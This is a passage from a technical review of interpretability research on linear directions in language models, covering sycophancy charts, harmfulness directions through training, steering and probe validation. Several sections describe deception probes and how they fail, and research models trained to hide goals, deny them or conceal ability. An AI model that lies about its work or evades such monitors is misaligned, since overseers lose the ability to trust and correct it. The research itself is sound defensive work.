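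Gemma's poor results may be due to the method, since Puri and colleagues successfully translated features from a Gemma reference model into Llama and Qwen. Anchor coordinates depend on cosines, which a few dimensions with very large values could dominate. Puri and colleagues used sparse-autoencoder features instead of Gemma's raw activations.

### Comparing sycophancy in 23 models

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* uses a more permissive method, canonical correlation analysis, to compare charts of sycophancy. Let Z_A and Z_B hold the coordinates of the same examples in two models. The method looks for the weighted sums of coordinates that are most strongly correlated:

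ρ_1 = max over a and b of corr(Z_A a, Z_B b)

Canonical correlation analysis then finds a second pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until the smaller chart has no dimensions left. Suppose A's coordinates measure flattery f and length l, while B's measure f + l and f − l. Neither of B's coordinates matches flattery, but half their sum equals f and half their difference equals l, so both canonical correlations are 1. Like Procrustes, the method ignores rotation, but it also ignores stretching.

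The researchers compared 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. In each model, a sparse classifier selected 42–101 neurons that predicted sycophancy. The chart consisted of the principal components that explained 90% of the variation in those neurons. The researchers built one version from the neurons' activations and another from their contributions to each layer's output. As a control, they repeated the analysis with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

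| Average over pairs of models | Activations: selected / random | Contributions: selected / random |
|---|---|---|
| First canonical correlation | 0.94 / 0.67 | 0.97 / 0.82 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.52 / 0.22 | 0.65 / 0.23 |
| Predicting one whole chart from the other | 0.47 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.23 |

The first row provides almost no evidence of a shared sycophancy direction, because random neurons also score highly. (The paper's summary table gives lower random values of 0.37 and 0.32, but its detailed discussion uses the ones above.) Chance explains little of their high scores, since with 6,678 examples and charts of this size, unrelated numbers would give a first correlation of at most about 0.25. More likely, random neurons in both models respond to the same features of the text, such as its topic or length.

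Even the selected neurons' advantage comes partly from how they were chosen. The classifier chose each model's neurons for predicting the same labels, so two charts that both separate sycophantic examples from the rest will correlate even if the models represent sycophancy in unrelated ways. The shared labels mainly raise one of the canonical correlations. The contribution charts have 12–38 dimensions, so one high correlation can't account for a mean of 0.65, and the charts probably share more than the label. Repeating the analysis on the sycophantic examples alone would show more clearly whether they do.

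The charts were most similar when one model was the instruction-tuned version of the other, with mean correlations of 0.75 for activations and 0.80 for contributions. For models from different families, the means were 0.48 and 0.64. A developer therefore has the best chance of reusing a map on a later version of the same model.

### Following one model through training

A model's first and longest training stage, pretraining, teaches it to predict text and produces a base model. Developers then often use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written answers. For a prompt x and an answer y, the loss is

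loss = −log p(y | x)

so training raises the probability of every token in the answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers instead, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻:

loss = −log σ(β [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under the model it started from, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

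The second half of *Rewriting or Reweighting?* follows Llama-3.1-8B through both kinds of training, towards and away from sycophancy and towards and away from repetition. The researchers compared the chart before and after training by its overlap, which is the mean squared cosine of the principal angles:

S = (cos²θ_1 + … + cos²θ_k) / k

Overlap ranges from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 1 for identical subspaces. Two planes with principal angles of 0° and 50° have an overlap of (1 + 0.41)/2, or about 0.71.

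Over both behaviours and both directions of training, the mean overlap with the base model was 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.939 after DPO. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, whereas DPO mostly changes how the model uses the geometry it already has. The results for sycophancy suggest a simpler explanation:

| Training | Overlap with base | Preference for sycophantic answers | Separation kept by the base chart |
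|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning towards sycophancy | 0.77 | 0.65 | 97% |
| Fine-tuning away from it | 0.80 | 0.33 | 81% |
| DPO towards sycophancy | 0.94 | 0.47 | 100% |
| DPO away from it | 0.94 | 0.44 | 99% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO, towards | 0.72 | 0.67 | 88% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO, away | 0.70 | 0.30 | 82% |

Training in opposite directions produced models whose preference scores differed by 0.32 with fine-tuning but by only 0.04 with DPO. DPO may have preserved the chart because it hardly changed the behaviour. Comparing checkpoints at which both methods had changed sycophancy equally would help to test this. Adding DPO after fine-tuning did not bring the chart back towards the base model.

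For repetition, the overlap may partly reflect one or two replaced dimensions rather than a turn of the whole subspace. DPO towards repetition gave an overlap of 0.96 and a mean angle of 3.59°. The reported distances imply charts with 25 dimensions. If 24 of them had stayed the same and one had been replaced by an orthogonal one, the overlap would be 24/25 = 0.96 and the mean angle 90°/25 = 3.6°. The results for DPO away from repetition similarly fit two replaced dimensions. This could happen if the classifier selected one or two different neurons after training, even if the remaining neurons worked as before.

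### Harmfulness directions during OLMo's training

Maruyama and Pace tracked directions over a much longer period of training, using 39 checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 7B from the start of pretraining to the finished assistant. At each checkpoint, they computed a difference in means between harmless prompts and seven kinds of harmful ones, such as hate speech, financial crime and privacy violations.

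Directions from neighbouring checkpoints were similar, but they changed sharply between training phases. The largest shift came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning and persisted through DPO and the final model. This agrees with the Llama results, although here too fine-tuning may simply have involved more training. Much of the change was probably a general reorganisation of the model rather than new learning about harm, because the seven directions changed at nearly the same times.

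Directions found at earlier checkpoints often still detected harmful prompts at later ones. Directions found after about 80,000 steps of pretraining worked well at later checkpoints, including after fine-tuning. Those found at 1,000 and 10,000 steps worked during pretraining but got worse afterwards.

However, even the randomly initialised model gave a very high AUROC on ordinary test prompts, and its direction also scored well when Maruyama and Pace applied it to much later checkpoints. The harmful and harmless prompts used different words, and even an untrained model's activations carry information about words. When a language model rewrote the prompts with different vocabulary, the AUROC early in training fell from about 0.9 to 0.6–0.8 for some kinds of harm. The untrained model's AUROC came close to chance only when the harmless prompts were edited copies of the harmful ones. A direction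 that seems to carry over may therefore be detecting vocabulary in both models.

When used to steer the finished model, the earliest directions made its output incoherent or failed to control refusal. Directions from 100,000 steps onwards had modest effects of the expected kind, and those from after fine-tuning raised refusals much more strongly. An old direction can therefore still be a usable detector when it no longer steers the model well.

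### When the whole persona space moves

Fine-tuning can also shift the role vectors of many characters at once. Training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice, sometimes makes it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Researchers can measure how this training changes persona space by computing the same role vectors before and after it and subtracting one set from the other.

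In several small and medium-sized open models, the roles mostly moved together, and one average shift accounted for most of the change. A narrowly fine-tuned model that stayed aligned also shifted, so movement alone is not a sign of misalignment. How far the assistant moved compared with the other roles tracked misalignment better. Steering against the common shift reduced misalignment in Qwen models but not in Llama. These results are suggestive at best, because each family had only three to five fine-tuned models.

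Even a harmless common shift can make an old threshold unusable. Suppose the assistant's activations average 7 along the Assistant Axis, a pirate's average 1, and an alarm sounds below 5. If fine-tuning lowers every projection by 3, the averages become 4 and −2. The gap between the roles is still 6, so the axis separates them as well as before, but the alarm now sounds for a typical assistant response. A developer could keep the direction but would have to reset the alarm threshold and, if using activation capping, its floor.

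### When an old map can still be used

An old map is most likely to work for detection in a later version of the same model. In the fine-tuned Llama models, the original sycophancy chart achieved 81–97% of the separation of a new chart, even though the overlap was only about 0.8. This is possible because overlap counts every dimension equally, while detection needs only the dimensions that distinguish the two classes. To decide whether to keep a chart, a developer should therefore measure detection on answers from the new model rather than rely on overlap.

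Reusing an old steering vector after fine-tuning saves little work, because computing a new difference in means takes only a few thousand responses. Reuse saves much more when the map is a catalogue of thousands of labelled features, or when nobody has examples of the behaviour in the new model. In both cases, the old map can suggest where to look, but somebody still has to check the entries that matter.

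Even a perfectly preserved map does not mean that the model behaves as before. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* approximates the probability of a behaviour as

p ≈ σ(β·z + τ)

where z is the activation's position in the chart, β is how strongly each coordinate affects the behaviour (unrelated to the β in DPO), and τ is a constant. Suppose the chart has one dimension, with z = 1, β = 1 and τ = −2. The probability is σ(−1), or 27%. If training moves typical activations to z = 3, it becomes σ(1), or 73%. Raising β to 3 while z stays at 1 has the same effect. The chart itself is unchanged in both cases, so the overlap is exactly 1 although the behaviour has become almost three times as common.

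Overlap also does not show which way a behaviour has changed. The Llama models fine-tuned towards and away from sycophancy had similar overlaps with the base model (0.77 and 0.80), but one preferred sycophantic answers about twice as strongly as the other.

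## Testing whether a direction is real and keeps its meaning

A researcher needs to know that a direction reflects something in the model it came from before moving it to another model or adding it to a map. A difference in means gives a direction even when the labels are random, and with few examples that direction may separate the two groups very well. Even a real direction can change its meaning when the model plays another character or the conversation becomes unusual.

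### How meaningless labels can produce a direction

Suppose five examples each lie along their own axis, at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, so they have nothing in common. The first two are labelled positive, the next two negative, and the fifth is held out. The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0). Both positive examples project to 0.5 and both negative ones to −0.5, which gives an AUROC of 1.0. Any other split of the four into pairs gives the same AUROC. The fifth example projects to zero whatever its label, so the direction can't classify new examples.

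The separation arises because each example is part of the average that defines its own class. Suppose activations are pure noise, spread equally over d independent dimensions, and a researcher randomly splits n of them into two equal classes. The difference in means then separates those same examples with

AUROC ≈ Φ(√(2d/n))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. With as many dimensions as examples, this comes to 0.92. With thirty times as many, it is practically 1. Real activations vary mostly along a much smaller number of directions, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

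The standard remedy is cross-validation. The researcher sets some examples aside, computes the direction from the rest, uses it to score the ones set aside, and repeats this until every example has been scored.

### A search for a capitulation direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, describe a direction that looked real but wasn't. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer in four separate conversations, each with a different message: doubt without a reason, a claim of expertise, an appeal to the model's sympathy, and a claim that everyone else disagreed. When the first answer was right, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of conversations and Llama in 43.1%. They wanted to know whether the activations just before the second answer show that a model is about to give in.

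Labelling these conversations was difficult because a reply can mention the correct answer while rejecting it, as in "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus". Searching replies for the correct answer underestimated capitulation by about 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama, so the researchers used a judge model to identify each reply's final answer. The first results still gave Qwen a perfect score on the trivia, because the program that processed the judge's verdicts searched for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT".

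Some questions make a model give in more often than others, so an ordinary difference in means could partly reflect their topics. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore compared conversations about the same question:

v = (1/|Q|) Σ_{q in Q} (average activation when the model gave in on q − average when it held firm on q)

Q is the set of questions on which the model gave in at least once and held firm at least once (48 for Qwen and 40 for Llama). The researchers left out conversations in which the model dropped its answer without choosing another.

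A pilot in Qwen used 52 conversations about 13 questions, and each activation had 1,536 dimensions. The direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the same conversations used to find it. The score was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer, which should make a reader suspicious. When the researchers held out whole questions, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Holding out single conversations would not have been enough, because conversations about the same question are nearly identical.

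The AUROC without cross-validation at the chosen layer fell from 0.79 to 0.62 as the sample grew from 52 to 355 conversations. The noise formula gives both values if d is about 17. The formula ignores the matching by question, so the agreement is only rough, but it suggests that noise alone could have produced the pilot result.

The full samples gave these AUROCs:

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
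|---|---|---|
| Scored on the same conversations | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Scored on held-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Average with shuffled labels | 0.504 | 0.487 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For the shuffled rows, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels within each question and reran the whole analysis, repeating this 20 times. The threshold is the average of those runs plus two standard deviations. The researchers had decided beforehand that a direction would pass only if it beat this threshold and reached 0.70 on held-out questions, and the direction failed in both models.

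The positive control used the same procedure to find a direction that certainly exists, the one separating prompts with a pushback message from prompts without one. It scored perfectly, which shows that the code worked. But the test was very easy because the two kinds of prompt also differ in length and format. A control with a weaker known signal, such as one that should score about 0.75, would better show whether the method could have found a subtle direction.

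Qwen's 0.582 is slightly above its threshold, but this is poor evidence of even a weak capitulation direction. It was the highest score from 28 layers, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be high by chance. The score may also reflect which pushback message the user sent rather than whether Qwen would give in. The models always chose their most likely next token, so conversations about the same question differed only in the pushback message and what followed from it. Bare doubt made Qwen give in most often. Based on how often each message made Qwen give in, a detector based only on which message was sent would have an AUROC of about 0.57 on these conversations. Shuffling labels within a question breaks the link between message and outcome, so it can't rule out this explanation.

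The null result applies to one way of reading two very small models. A clear direction might exist in larger models, at other token positions, or in the attention heads, where Genadi and colleagues could steer sycophancy. A subspace or a curved boundary might also separate the conversations when a single direction cannot. An AUROC of 0.70 is not a proven minimum for steering either. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, differences in means with AUROCs as low as 0.60 steered better than the best detectors. Aamir and Bin Adil did not try steering because they had planned to test causal effects only if the direction passed.

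The study also illustrates why it helps to fix the test in advance. In a pilot with 50 questions, Qwen dropped its answer five times without giving another, always after the message that everyone disagreed. The pattern was statistically significant and had an obvious explanation, since the message includes a request to "double-check", which a model might say it can't do. The pattern disappeared with four times as much data.

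### Choosing what to shuffle

The use of meaningless labels as a baseline became well known through *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives inputs random labels that a probe can learn only by memorising them. Barez and colleagues define a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A flexible probe can be accurate on both, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the activations contain the property or the probe learned the answers. In the 2019 study's part-of-speech tests, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective.

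A control is most useful when it keeps the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed states from different positions in a model's written reasoning to predict which would lead to success. Success was more common at some positions than at others, so a probe might score well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only within each position, which kept each position's success rate but randomised which of its states were labelled successes. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

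The same idea would improve the capitulation study. Shuffling labels among conversations with the same pushback message would keep each message's success rate, so a direction that captured only which message was used would do no better than its shuffled-label control.

### When the model plays another character

Cross-validation tests a direction on more examples of the same kind, so it can miss changes that occur when the model takes on a different role. Most researchers compute trait directions from a model acting as its default assistant, but a developer may most need a monitor when the model has left that role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) re-extracts trait vectors while prompts make the model play other characters. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness differed between characters, in a pattern that was consistent across traits. These differences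 corresponded to differences in the effects of steering and in how well probes worked. A vector from the default assistant may therefore become less reliable as the model moves away from that role.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks. They used the choices to give each task a preference score, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations. The predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for new tasks, and at 0.83 when the probe had seen no tasks on the same topic.

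They then applied the probe to 500 harmful tasks and 500 benign ones on matching topics. With the default assistant, benign tasks scored 4.52 higher on average. When a prompt made the model play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. As a control, the researchers trained a probe on a separate text-embedding model that read the same conversations. This probe still scored benign tasks 1.01 higher, so different words in the prompt probably don't fully explain the reversal.

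A label such as "task the current character prefers" would fit this direction for both the assistant and the evil character, whereas "harmless task" would be wrong for the evil character. Even the better label has limits, because the assistant's probe predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of their variation. Some information carries over, since assuming that the evil character shared the assistant's preferences would have given a correlation of −0.15. Gilg and colleagues found that information carried over between every pair among seven characters, and pushing activations along the direction changed the choices of all the characters they steered.

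### When a conversation changes what counts as true

A model may take on a new role without any instruction to do so. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on yes-or-no questions to separate factual answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B. They measured the separation by the margin

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

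where φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q. A negative margin means that false answers score higher than factual ones.

The margin became negative when a user announced an "opposite day" and gave just two examples. This was not very surprising, because the probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and found a direction that still separated true from false under that instruction.

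They tested the improved direction on a conversation about the model's consciousness and on one about chakras in which the model eventually describes itself as a god. The margin stayed positive throughout for questions on general science, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but became negative for questions about the subject of each conversation. When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the margin changed sign each time the role changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, perhaps because the model had not played a part in them.

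The model's own answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The direction therefore seems to follow what the current character would call true, and Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. They tested few conversations, and the right answers to questions about a model's consciousness are open to dispute, though less so for questions about chakras.

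This makes the failure easy to miss. If a developer checked a truth monitor during a long conversation by asking a few general-knowledge questions, the monitor would pass even if it was misclassifying every claim about the subject under discussion. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and slight in the 4-billion one, so a check on a small model could also miss it.

### One deception probe or several

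A monitor would be most valuable for detecting deception, but deception may have no single direction, even in the default assistant. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* by training probes on pairs of system prompts. Both prompts in a pair preceded the same factual statement, but one told the model to be honest and the other told it to deceive. They wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten sets of responses from Gemma 2 9B.

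A general honest-or-deceptive pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe separately for each test set gave 0.797. Part of that last gain comes from choosing each probe after seeing its test results. When the researchers chose the best probe using half of each test set, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the specialisation is at least partly real.

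The probes also don't separate the 16 kinds of deception well. Scores from six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, were highly correlated. On artificial data for each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in only 8 of 16 cases. A few directions might therefore cover most of the 16 kinds.

Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive. But the two classes differed only in their prompts, as in Bajwa and Poesio's training data, so the probes may have detected the instruction instead. The general probe also flagged harmless fiction. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and the probe marked its truthful admission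 as deceptive. On one test set, the general probe's AUROC was 0.374, so honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies.

Narrow training data may explain part of the problem. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations from 28 sources, and the results kept improving as they added data. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 at identifying steps in which an AI agent was pursuing a hidden task. On most of the larger models, averaged linear probes scored within 0.05 of much more complex ones. On Kimi K3, one of the largest, they scored only 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the more complex probes.

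After each step, the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, followed by the answer "No". The probe compared the activations for that answer with those for "Yes". Sabotage, concealment and bluffing can all lead to the same false denial, so the question turns several kinds of deception into one that is easier to detect. The result therefore doesn't show that all deception has one internal form. A developer could use this method without settling how many directions deception has, but a map would still need to label the entry "false denial" rather than "deception".

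### What a deception label has to establish

All these scores depend on the test examples being labelled correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. A false statement counts as strategic deception only if the model believes something different and intends to mislead.

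Intent is hard to distinguish from habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. Researchers could test this by having the owner act sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its approach. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise be acting on reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything.

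Role-play also makes the label uncertain. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and has reason to hide a breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the agent's posture and facial expression between lines of dialogue, as a novelist would. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, although the model may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction. Five of the ten test sets that Natarajan and colleagues used came from MASK, so some of their probes' apparent errors could be errors in the labels.

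A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept that identity even after they told it to stop role-playing. The same request nearly always made it drop the characters from MASK. So when Gemini writes "I am Qwen" in that conversation, the statement is false but may be honest.

One way to avoid the problem of intent is to look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes are false. A model that believes a test failed but reports that it passed has stated a knowing falsehood, even if the test actually passed. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes: clear evidence in the conversation, such as a test result; a different answer that the model gives consistently when nothing pressures it to lie; or training that required the model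 to learn the fact.

They applied the third kind to models that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two such models can give the same denial word for word, one truthfully and the other falsely, so a reader couldn't tell from the transcript which was lying. In one such comparison, their probe distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

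Another of their models promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers but not to free users. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the free-tier character "believes" it has no hidden goal. That is plausible, given how much personas affect other directions, but the probe may instead have failed to detect a lie. If disagreement with the probe counts as evidence that the label is wrong, the probe can never fail. The researchers found some independent support in a similar case, with a model trained to hide its mathematical ability, where the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

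If labels are based on a model's written reasoning, any lie that the model doesn't write about is labelled honest. Another approach is to challenge the model's claims and see whether it backs down. In *When role playing do models believe what they say*, a model playing a character backed away from claims about the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once thought carried light. Models with harmful fine-tuning defended their false claims about half the time. But the small models in the capitulation study gave up correct answers more than 40% of the time under mild pressure, so backing down is weak evidence that a model never believed what it said.

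### Checks before a direction goes on a map

A direction should pass these checks before a researcher gives it a label that others will rely on:

- Score it on whole questions or conversations that played no part in computing it. The pilot direction for capitulation fell from 0.81 to 0.53 under this test.
- Repeat the full procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, and keep any shortcut that might explain the result. Otherwise a direction that reads only the user's pushback message could pass.
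- Try the same procedure on a known direction, preferably a faint one. Detecting whether a message is present at all was too easy to show that the method could find capitulation.
- Set the pass mark and choose the comparisons before seeing the results, since a striking pattern in five conversations disappeared in a larger sample.
- Test it with other characters and late in long conversations, using questions about the subject under discussion. General-knowledge questions missed the reversal in Gemma.
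- Include other kinds of the behaviour and innocent cases that resemble it. A general deception probe flagged fiction and a truthful spokesperson.
- For deception, record the evidence for what the model believed and intended in each example, and collect it without using the probe. A false sentence may be fiction, a reflex or an honest mistake.

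## Testing what changing a direction does

A direction that detects a behaviour may not influence what the model writes, so researchers also steer the model along the direction and measure the behaviour. This can show that the direction affects the behaviour over some range of steering strengths. Researchers need further evidence to show that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, or that a quite different vector would not have worked as well.

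### What a steering experiment can show

The basic result is a dose-response curve, which plots the behaviour against the steering strength. The curve should rise for positive strengths and fall for negative ones. Testing both signs helps to rule out effects that come merely from pushing hard. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested contrastive activation addition on seven behaviours in four models with 7–8 billion parameters. For three of the behaviours, a language model also scored free-form answers from 0 to 4:

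| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy changed as expected, but hallucination increased under both positive and negative steering. If Raj had tested only positive steering, the hallucination result would have looked like a success. The hallucination directions had looked better on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, where steering shifted results the intended way in 7 of 8 tests.

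Researchers also compare a steering vector with random vectors of equal length. However, equally long vectors can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore matched the vectors by how much they changed predictions on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

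Here p_i and q_i are the probabilities of token i without and with steering. They kept the average close to 0.1, which is about the value produced when two tokens go from 50% each to 71% and 29%.

In Qwen3-14B, a steering vector against sycophancy raised the score of the non-sycophantic answer, relative to the sycophantic one, by 4.23. Reversing the vector lowered it by 3.90, so the effect depends almost entirely on the sign. None of 320 random vectors raised it as much, but they still raised it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the original vector's effect. If steering had a purely linear effect, random vectors would average about zero, because each direction is as likely as its opposite. Evidently, some changes to the activations make this model look less sycophantic even though they are unrelated to sycophancy.

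Raj's random vectors produced an average gain close to zero, compared with 12.4 percentage points for the learned vectors. But Raj counted a fall in the behaviour as a gain when steering was negative, so a shift that went the same way under positive and negative steering would mostly cancel out of the average.

Luo and colleagues also tried 320 vectors from the subspace in which activations varied most, and 320 built from the original examples after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. Many of these were similar to the original vector. Grouping all 960 by their cosine with it gave the following averages:

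| Cosine with the original | −0.88 | −0.49 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect, as a share of the original's | −80% | −17% | 29% | 54% | 73% | 85% | 91% | 97% |

A vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.30 to the direction being tested had almost three quarters of its effect. So even if a direction outperforms random vectors, many other directions might do nearly as well.

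The table also shows why shuffled labels can be too strict a control for steering. If every pair of examples differed by the same vector, swapping labels could only shorten, reverse or cancel the average difference, so any nonzero result would have a cosine of 1 or −1 with the original. In the real data, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Four of them beat it, all with cosines above 0.8. A direction may therefore fail to beat its shuffled versions because some of them point in a similar direction.

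Steering with a vector can have a large effect that reverses with the sign, yet change a different behaviour from the one the vector is labelled with. For example, if the user is wrong in every test, contradicting the user can't be distinguished from telling the truth. Luo and colleagues separated the two using 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They steered two models and scored each in two ways. In all four cases, steering raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong, but in three of them it lowered that score when the user was right. Those vectors seem to have made the model more likely to contradict the user rather than more truthful.

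Results differed from the previous test when people graded free-form answers. Steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had failed both versions of that test, state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, with no clear harm to its answers to users who were right. Qwen had passed one version, but its free-form answers to users who were wrong hardly improved. A label such as "reduces sycophancy" should therefore specify the type of answer used to test it.

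### Whether the model normally uses the direction

Steering can put a model into a state it never reaches by itself. Suppose an activation is (a, b, c), the later layers produce flattery in proportion to a + c, and c is always zero in ordinary conversations. Ordinary flattery then comes entirely from a, but adding (0, 0, 1) increases flattery exactly as much as adding (1, 0, 0), and both have a perfect dose-response curve.

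Removing each of these two directions can distinguish them. Projecting out (0, 0, 1) changes nothing in ordinary conversations, while projecting out (1, 0, 0) eliminates the flattery. Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The removal test requires prompts that already elicit the behaviour from the unsteered model, and a comparison with removing random directions.

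If removing a direction has no effect, the model may still use it, but another part of the model may be able to produce the same behaviour. This was probably the case for the sycophantic personas that Jain and colleagues studied. Removal can also change behaviour when the model doesn't normally use the direction, if setting the projection to zero takes the activation outside its usual range. The best evidence of normal use would come from adding and removing the direction while keeping projections within the range found in ordinary answers.

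### Why many vectors can have the same effect

Suppose an activation is (a, b) and the later layers use only a. Let v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). The later layers send u to zero, so v and v + u have exactly the same effect on the output at every strength. Yet their cosine is

v·(v + u) / (‖v‖ ‖v + u‖) = 1 / (1 × √2) ≈ 0.71

The same is true of any u that is orthogonal to v and equally long. Adding 10u instead of u leaves the effect unchanged but lowers the cosine with v to 0.10. No experiment that only adds vectors and observes the output can determine which of these vectors is the model's "flattery direction".

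*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* generalises this argument. Let J be the Jacobian of the next-token scores with respect to the activation. Adding αv then changes the scores by approximately αJv. If Ju = 0, then

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

and any multiple of u works too, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. In the paper's terms, the steering vector is not identifiable.

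The result holds only if the later layers are smooth enough, and the steering weak enough, for the linear approximation to hold. Steering must also be able to affect the output, and the prompts must be varied enough to reveal differences in the trait. Finally, the rank of J, the number of independent directions that affect the output, must be smaller than the number of dimensions in the activation, because otherwise J would map no nonzero direction to zero.

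The proof also uses one u for every prompt, although J changes from prompt to prompt. If (0, 1) had no effect on the later layers on one prompt and (1, 0) had none on another, J would send some direction to zero each time, but no single u would work for both. Exact equivalence is therefore hard to achieve. Later layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so most pushes probably change the final scores at least slightly. More plausibly, many directions have only a small effect on the trait a researcher is measuring.

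The experiments support this weaker version. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, then added random vectors orthogonal to the steering vectors. This changed trait scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

However, when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed the next-token scores 54–105% as much as steering had. If the later layers had mapped the added vector to zero, the scores would not have changed.

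The paper stresses that this change was smaller than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one, with ratios of 0.47–0.73. Geometry explains much of this difference. Two orthogonal vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as v and v + u, so the ratio would be about 0.71 if every direction mattered equally. The ratios in Qwen were close to this, at 0.67–0.73.

The paper's estimate of how many directions the later layers ignore is also weak. It counts the directions along which activations hardly varied over 200 prompts. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so most of a 4,096-dimensional space would look unused whatever the later layers did. The researchers acknowledge they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones J sends to zero.

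The linear argument still holds, and several kinds of evidence could narrow the choice, including how activations vary in practice. If ordinary flattery moves activations along v and never along u, then v is a better description of what the model does than v + u.

Projecting vectors out can also distinguish between those that have the same effect when added. Suppose v = (1, 0), u = (0, 1), and the later layers use only the first coordinate of the activation (2, 6). Projecting out v leaves (0, 6), so the later layers use 0, while projecting out v + u leaves (−2, 2), so they use −2. Testing more prompts would also rule out vectors that were equivalent only on the original prompts, and recording activations at later layers would show where the effect of u disappears.

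The paper suggests additional constraints, such as requiring the vector to be sparse or to work the same way across different kinds of text, but does not test them. A constraint can narrow the options to a single vector that is still wrong. In the example, sparsity would favour (1, 0) over (1, 1), but only because the axes happen to line up with what the later layers use.

### Side effects on other behaviours

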